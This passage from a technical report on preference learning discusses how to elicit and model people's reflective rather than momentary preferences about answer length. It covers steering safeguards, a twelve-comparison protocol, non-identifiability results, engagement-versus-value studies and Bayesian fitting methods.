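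Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing participants the partial return or regret of each stretch, training them to calculate it, and rewording the question. Both showing the numbers and training participants moved answers towards whichever model the researchers had chosen. Rewording had significant effects only for some models and settings. When participants trained in one grid world and then judged routes in another, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the other participants.

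This can be useful when people already know what they value and the question is how they turn those values into a choice. All the participants had learned the points system, and the researchers aimed to leave those values unchanged. Training participants in the partial return model made their answers fit it better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

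The experiment didn't measure what people would endorse on reflection. The same methods could push people towards either of two rival models, so a shift towards one doesn't show that they would stand by it. If a builder told a reader always to pick the shorter of two equally accurate answers, the reader's test-retest agreement could reach 100 per cent and a personal model could predict every choice, but the model would have learned the builder's instruction rather than the reader's preference. Higher consistency and better predictions are therefore not enough to show that a procedure made people's answers more considered.

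### Guarding against steering

Anyone prompted to reconsider also learns something about what the builder thinks is relevant. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes existing approaches to revising choices as involving some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, for example, learned the rules before they made the choices that broke them. A builder can't remove this influence completely, but can limit and measure it.

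The reasons should be true, equally prominent and similar in number for each side. The person should write down her own reasons before she sees anyone else's. In a pilot study, the builder can measure how strongly the reasons steer people by randomly assigning each participant a script that leans towards short answers or one that leans towards long answers. If people choose short answers 70 per cent of the time with the first script and 40 per cent with the second, changing the script moves the result by 30 points. A 55 per cent majority under the balanced script would then be weak evidence of what people prefer.

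Another check is to offer opposite rules, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. The builder can show "when two answers are equally accurate, give me the shorter one" on one screen and the same rule with "longer" on another. Someone who accepts both is probably agreeing with whatever she reads.

A control group should judge the same pairs again after the same delay, without any reasons or suggestions. The difference between the groups then measures the effect of the prompts beyond that of time and inconsistency. Suppose everyone is like the reader and only the prompts reverse their preference. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in long answers from 67 to 33 per cent requires about 32 independent comparisons in each group, and the same chance of detecting the rise in changed answers from 44 to 56 per cent requires about 310. A real study needs more in both cases, because several answers from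 one person are not independent.

Finally, the builder should ask the person some weeks later, without repeating the earlier arguments, whether she still endorses the result. If her preference lasts only as long as the conversation, the builder shouldn't treat it as settled. Keeping the transcript lets someone else see which considerations she raised and which the language model suggested.

### A protocol for twelve comparisons

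The following protocol uses four questions about paperwork. Each has two equally accurate answers, one of 300 words and a more direct one of 80. The reader judges each pair three times, which makes twelve comparisons.

| When | Comparisons | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 4 | She reads both answers and picks one on sight. The system randomises which is on the left. |
| One week later | 4 | She writes one reason for each kind of answer, then sees her reading record and a fixed set of reasons in random order. She chooses, sees her first choice and confirms or changes her answer. She can also say that neither is better or that she can't compare them. |
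| End of the same session | – | She reads a plain statement of the result, such as "You prefer short answers to questions about paperwork", and can accept, change or reject it. |
| Three weeks after that, at a different time of day | 4 | She judges the pairs again without seeing the reasons or her earlier choices, then says whether she still accepts the statement. |

When the builder first uses the protocol, a randomly chosen quarter of the people should follow the same schedule without the reading record, the reasons or the statement.

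The last eight judgements give only a rough estimate of a mild preference. If the reader picks the short answer two times in three on reflection, and her judgements are independent, there is a 74 per cent chance that most of the eight will favour short answers, a 17 per cent chance of a tie, and a 9 per cent chance that most will favour long answers. If she remembers her earlier choices, the judgements contain even less information. The builder should therefore compare them with her response to the statement. If the two disagree, the system can show her the conflict once and, if she doesn't resolve it, record that she has no settled preference.

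The protocol is also slow. At 240 words a minute, reading the answers alone takes 19 minutes across the three sessions, about as long as the dialogue in IRDA. The protocol covers only paperwork, so a builder who also wants to know which answers the person prefers about medicine needs another twelve comparisons. It makes the most sense for kinds of request that the person makes often, or for which her choices on sight conflict with what she says she wants.

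## Fitting the model to reflective answers

Considered answers are scarce. The twelve-comparison protocol yields only eight of them from the invented reader, all about paperwork, while an assistant can collect hundreds of momentary choices during ordinary use.

If momentary and considered choices are treated as the same data, a few considered choices have little effect on the model. Suppose a person has made 100 momentary choices between long and short answers, 67 of them for the long one, and nine considered choices, six of them for the short one. Fitting the model to the momentary choices alone gives a score gap of 0.71 in favour of long answers. Adding the nine considered choices lowers the gap only to 0.58, so the model would still favour long answers.

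### Why choices alone cannot settle it

Without further assumptions, we can't work out which of her momentary choices were mistakes and use that to recover her reflective preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including every bias and lapse. An observer sees only the actions, and any actions are compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce them whatever the person wanted.

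The same thing happens in a preference model. If the reader's weight on length is 0.69 and she acts on it, she picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers two times in three. She would pick it just as often if her weight were −0.69 and she systematically acted against her wishes. A more plausible version adds a bias to her reflective weight. A reflective weight of 0.69 with no bias predicts the same choices as a weight of 0 with a bias of 0.69, or a weight of −0.70 with a bias of 1.39.

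More choices of the same kind won't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because Armstrong and Mindermann find that some of the simplest explanations are useless. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. In one useless explanation, the person wants nothing and happens to behave as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she did at each moment. These explanations add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter because each has to reproduce that behaviour.

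They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is longer. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Even without this argument, simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes very little extra code.

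People still often infer what others want and reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them.

This argument also applies to considered answers. What the reader picks after a week's thought is still behaviour, and the builder could choose a planner that attributes it to tiredness or politeness. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own rationality vary with how the question is presented. Considered answers can settle the matter only because the builder has decided, under a stated procedure, that they count. This decision is also a normative assumption, but the reader can see it and reject its result.

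### Assuming how people go wrong

A builder could instead assume that people's mistakes take a particular form. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) points out that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit will mislead a model that treats all errors as random. The model may predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what the person values.

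A preference model can allow for temptation through hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. $110 tomorrow is then worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23, so when both rewards are about a month away, the same person prefers to wait the extra day.

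In their example, an imaginary person walks through a small grid to find a meal. Each restaurant gives some of its value on arrival and some a step later, so a doughnut shop can be tempting to someone standing next to it. The person ate at the doughnut shop in two of three episodes and at a vegetarian cafe in the other. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The model that estimated preferences and discounting together gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the cafe.

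This is only slightly better than even, and it rises if the model assigns a lower prior probability to large random errors. In a related experiment, 120 people judged why an imaginary walker had taken a particular route, and they also favoured explanations based on temptation. Their agreement with the model shows that its assumptions resemble ordinary ones, but not that they are true, because the walker had no actual preference to check.

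Routes are also more informative than pairwise comparisons. If someone heads for the cafe but turns off at the doughnut shop, the route shows both the plan and the lapse. To get similar information from the reader, a builder could sometimes ask her to choose the length of next week's answers before she sees them. If long answers tempt her only when they are in front of her, she will choose shorter ones in advance.

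*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a more optimistic result for a narrower problem. It considers yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, where the goal is to learn how the person trades one kind of mistake against another. Under certain conditions, an observer can identify this trade-off exactly even though the person decides imperfectly, and greater uncertainty makes this easier. The conditions are again assumptions about the decision-maker, so a builder would have to check that they hold for someone glancing at two answers.

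### A user with two systems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a similar conflict in people who scroll through a feed. An impulsive system 1 moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. Otherwise, a forward-looking system 2 decides whether to stay. The model's normative assumption is that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones.

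Let v be an item's average value to system 2, and W the value of spending the time elsewhere. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, and system 1 is hooked with probability p. The expected value and length of a session are then

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term of each covers the items system 2 wanted. The second covers those the person consumes after system 2 has had enough.

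Take v = 3 and W = 1. With q = 0.8 and p = 0, people view 5 items per session on average, and the session is worth 10 to them. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, they also view 5 items on average, but the session is worth only 1. A platform that records only session length can't tell these two feeds apart. If it makes the second feed more addictive by raising p to 0.8, sessions lengthen to 6 items on average but are worth nothing to the people using it. If p rises any further, people stop coming.

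Sessions can also get longer without adding value when people need more time to get what they came for, for example when they have to watch a series of instructional videos instead of one short one. A long answer to a simple question can also waste time.

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend small surveys as a second source of data. Surveys produce far too few answers to replace behavioural data, but they can help identify where those data are trustworthy. If people who use the second feed say they wanted 2 items but consumed 5, the excess of 3 equals p/(1 − p), so p = 0.75. The platform shouldn't simply minimise this excess, though, because it is also zero for people who never visit.

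A builder can use considered answers in the same way, to learn when momentary choices are a good guide to what a person prefers on reflection. The reader may pick long answers about both medicine and paperwork, and later regret only the ones about paperwork. Her choices about medicine could then go into the fit unchanged.

### Anchoring behaviour to a trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, turn this into a statistical method. They treat whether a user values a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, which clicks, replies and retweets reflect imperfectly. The modeller assumes in advance what one behaviour, called the anchor, implies about V. For Twitter, Milli et al. used clicking "See less often" as the anchor and took it to mean that the user almost certainly did not value the tweet.

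An invented example shows how the anchor helps interpret other behaviour. Suppose users value half of all tweets, flag 1 per cent of them with "See less often", and never flag one they value. They then flag 2 per cent of the tweets they don't value. If they flag 0.2 per cent of the tweets they retweet, a tenth of those must be tweets they don't value, so a retweet implies a 90 per cent chance that the user values the tweet. If they flag 0.8 per cent of the tweets they reply to, a reply implies only a 60 per cent chance.

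The method needs three assumptions. The anchor must depend on value whatever else the user did, no other behaviour may depend on the anchor, and once a user has flagged a tweet, the behaviours that led up to the flag must provide no further information about its value. The invented case also assumes that flagging depends on value alone. The full model lets flagging depend on other behaviours and roughly estimates that dependence by comparing random recommendations with those an algorithm chose.

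Milli and colleagues ran the method on data from millions of users. It ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger than a click. They judged the results qualitatively, because better engagement figures would not show that the method measures value if engagement differs from value.

The anchor determines what the method measures. A click on "See less often" is a momentary choice, perhaps made in irritation, so anchoring to it would only make momentary preferences more consistent. To measure reflective preferences, a builder would need to anchor to considered answers. The model could then learn, for example, how likely the reader is to stand by her choice of a long answer if she read it to the end, and how likely if she stopped halfway. However, the protocol shows her the first choice before she confirms her considered answer, so the confirmed answer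 is not independent of the first choice. The builder should fit the anchor to the considered answer she gives before that reminder.

### The Twitter audit

A later audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), measured how far engagement departs from what people say they want. In February 2023, the team collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Users judged all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

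Overall, users rated the tweets the algorithm chose 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24). Internal experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent therefore overstated how much users wanted the tweets it showed them, at least the political ones.

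Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had rated highest, which was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and most of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply without giving people more content from their own side. Users had not asked for this rule, which reflects the researchers' values.

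The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of them selected for engagement, so a feed drawn from all of Twitter might look different. The sampled users were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

Milli and colleagues describe survey answers as more reflective than engagement. The answers probably are, since the question makes people stop and evaluate, but they aren't reflective preferences under the working definition. Each user answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" once, moments after reading the tweet and during a long questionnaire. Nobody gave them reasons on both sides, showed them how their answers conflicted or asked again later. Someone who said yes to attacks on the other party might stand by that answer after thinking about it, or might be embarrassed by it. A builder who anchored a model to these answers would learn which tweets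 people approve of at first sight.

### Three ways to fit the reader's weights

Suppose the reader has made so many momentary choices that her weight on length is known to be 0.69. She then reconsiders three pairs whose answers differ by one unit in length but not in directness, and chooses the shorter answer each time. A builder can combine these data in three ways.

**Considered answers only.** The builder fits a new weight to the three reconsidered pairs by the usual regularised logistic regression and ignores the momentary choices. This keeps any bias in those choices out of the result, but it also discards everything they show about tastes that reflection would not change, such as a liking for plain language.

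**A bias term.** The builder fits both kinds of answers together, with a reflective weight w and a bias b:

P(momentary choice of A) = σ((w + b)·δ)

P(considered choice of A) = σ(w·δ)

where δ is A's features minus B's. The bias can have a structure of its own. It might apply only to length, grow when someone answers in a hurry, or be partly shared by everyone. But with no considered answers, the priors alone decide how to divide 0.69 between w and b. If the prior variances are 1 for w and 0.5 for b, the fit assigns 0.46 to her reflective weight and 0.23 to bias, even though nothing she did supports that division.

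**A shifted starting point.** The builder centres the prior for the reflective weight on the momentary weight, then updates the estimate with the considered answers. The prior's variance represents how far people's reflective weights tend to lie from their momentary ones. This method is the easiest to add to an existing system because it only repeats the second stage of fitting with a different prior.

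For the last method, one Newton step is enough to show the result. At a weight of 0.69, the model gives the longer answer a probability of 0.67. Each choice of the shorter answer therefore pushes the weight down by 0.67, and the three together push it down by 2.0. The answers contribute a curvature of 3 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.67, and the prior contributes 1 divided by its variance. With variances of 0.5 and 0.1, the new weights are

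0.69 − 2.0/(0.67 + 2) = −0.06

0.69 − 2.0/(0.67 + 10) = 0.50

The table gives one Newton step for all three methods, starting from the centre of each prior. The first two methods also use the standard normal prior on the reflective weight.

| Method | Variance of the bias 0.5 | Variance of the bias 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Considered answers only | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Bias term | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| Shifted starting point | −0.06 | 0.50 |

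The bias term and the shifted starting point give nearly the same result, because they make almost the same assumption when the bias has no further structure. The variance matters much more. With a variance of 0.5, there is about a 54 per cent chance that she prefers shorter answers on reflection, and with 0.1 only about 5 per cent. Based on the same three answers, best-of-n selection would therefore show her the short answer every time in the first case and the long one every time in the second.

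The variance also determines how many reflective choices it takes to overrule a habit. With a variance of 0.5, the weight changes sign after she picks the short answer three times in a row on reflection, and with 0.1 it takes 14. If she picks the short answer only two times in three, it takes about 9 choices and 42 choices respectively. A builder who chooses 0.1 because it seems cautious will almost never collect enough of her considered answers to overrule the habit.

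This applies only when the momentary weight is well measured. In the original fit to three comparisons, the weight of 0.69 also had a variance of 0.69, which the builder must add to the variance of the bias. One step then gives −0.64 or −0.34, depending on the assumption, and both values favour short answers. Treating a rough momentary estimate as exact would give her first impressions far too much influence.

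### Estimating the bias from other people's revisions

The builder can't tell from one person's three answers how large the bias usually is, so they should estimate it from a panel. Suppose 50 people each make 40 momentary and 12 considered choices between answers that differ by one unit in length. The builder fits a momentary and a reflective weight to each person and takes the difference. If preferences are mild, sampling error alone gives these differences a variance of about 0.47. Subtracting this from the observed variance gives an estimate of the variance of the true bias, which is about 0.5 if the observed variance is 0.97 and about 0.1 if it is 0.57. With 50 people, the higher estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so the builder can usually distinguish these two cases but can't estimate the variance much more precisely.

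The protocol's control group shows how much of this variance comes from the delay alone, and the builder should subtract that amount. The variance may also differ between features and kinds of request. For example, people may often revise their choices about length but hardly ever those about accuracy.

The panel also gives an average bias. If people's weights on length typically fall by 0.4 on reflection, the reader's starting point should be 0.29 instead of 0.69. This will improve predictions on average, but it corrects her before she has reconsidered anything. The builder should tell her that the correction comes from other people and let her switch it off.

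The changes people make on reflection may also not follow a bell curve. Suppose reflection changes nothing for nine people in ten and lowers the weight by 1 for the tenth. The variance is then about 0.1, and under a bell curve with that variance, the reader has a 5 per cent chance of preferring short answers. Under the true distribution, her three short answers imply a 36 per cent chance that she is one of the people who changed. A builder should therefore look at the panel's revisions before summarising them in one number, and ask the reader to reconsider a few more pairs when the two distributions give different results.

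### Testing a reflective fit

The model should be scored by accuracy and log loss on pairs that the person has reconsidered and that were not used to fit it. On ordinary held-out choices, a model would score well for learning her momentary preferences instead of what she prefers on reflection.

The most informative pairs are reversals, where the reader's considered answer differs from her first one. But many reversals are only noise. She would change 44 per cent of her choices even without reflecting, and those changes go towards long and short answers equally often, so a model that always predicts the same length will be right on half of them. If reflection reverses her preference, she changes 56 per cent of her choices, four in five of them towards the short answer. A model that has learned her reflective preference will therefore be right on 80 per cent of the reversals, and one that has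 learned only her momentary preference will be right on 20 per cent.

Distinguishing 80 per cent from 50 with reasonable power takes about 20 reversals, or 36 reconsidered pairs. One person will rarely provide that many, so the builder has to pool results across people. To keep the comparison fair, the builder must hide the first choice on each test pair from the model, which could otherwise get every reversal right by predicting the opposite. The builder must also pick pairs for reconsideration at random. If people reconsider only the pairs on which they chose the long answer, every reversal will be towards the short one, whatever they prefer.

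A personal reflective model should also beat a pooled model that gives everyone the panel's average considered weights. If it doesn't, the builder has learned that people in general overrate length at first sight, but nothing about this reader in particular.

Good predictions a week later don't show that people will be glad of the result. To test that, the builder can randomly assign people to use either the reflective model or the momentary one for several weeks, then ask everyone to judge answers from both without knowing which is which. Approval from people who used the reflective model isn't enough, because they may have grown used to its answers. The evidence is much stronger if people who used the momentary model also prefer the reflective model's answers after considering them.

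Even the test of later endorsement depends on whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining success when a system can change the person it serves, and find that each either encourages influence that people might object to or is too cautious to be practical. Later endorsement is therefore best used as a check on a fit that has already passed the other tests, never as the training objective.

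### What has been tried with language models

Fitting the model only to considered answers is the one method that has been tested directly. Blair and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 in their reflective dialogues, but they didn't test what participants would have endorsed weeks later.

The evidence for modelling bias comes from other settings. Evans and colleagues inferred bias for an imaginary walker, Kleinberg and colleagues analysed it mathematically, and the anchoring method was applied to behaviour towards tweets. This report proposes using a bias term or a shifted starting point to fit one person's reflective weights in a preference model. The test on reversals and the trial lasting several weeks are also proposals.

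A language model can learn to answer from either side of a conflict between preferences. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on scenarios paired with two opposing preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them, and lowered the loss on both at once. With Llama 3.1, the trained model picked an option that matched the requested preference 88.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the two sides. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77 to 79 per cent with data from one side and 86.6 per cent with data from both, so most of the gain over one-sided fine-tuning came from including both sides in the data.

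A builder could try the same training with "at first sight" and "on reflection" as the two conditions, using pairs that people had judged both ways. The model could then predict preferences under either condition, but it would still need a person's own considered answers to learn how they differ from her first ones. Wang and colleagues' data can't supply those answers, because the opposing preferences in it are labels attached to the options, not successive judgements by one person.
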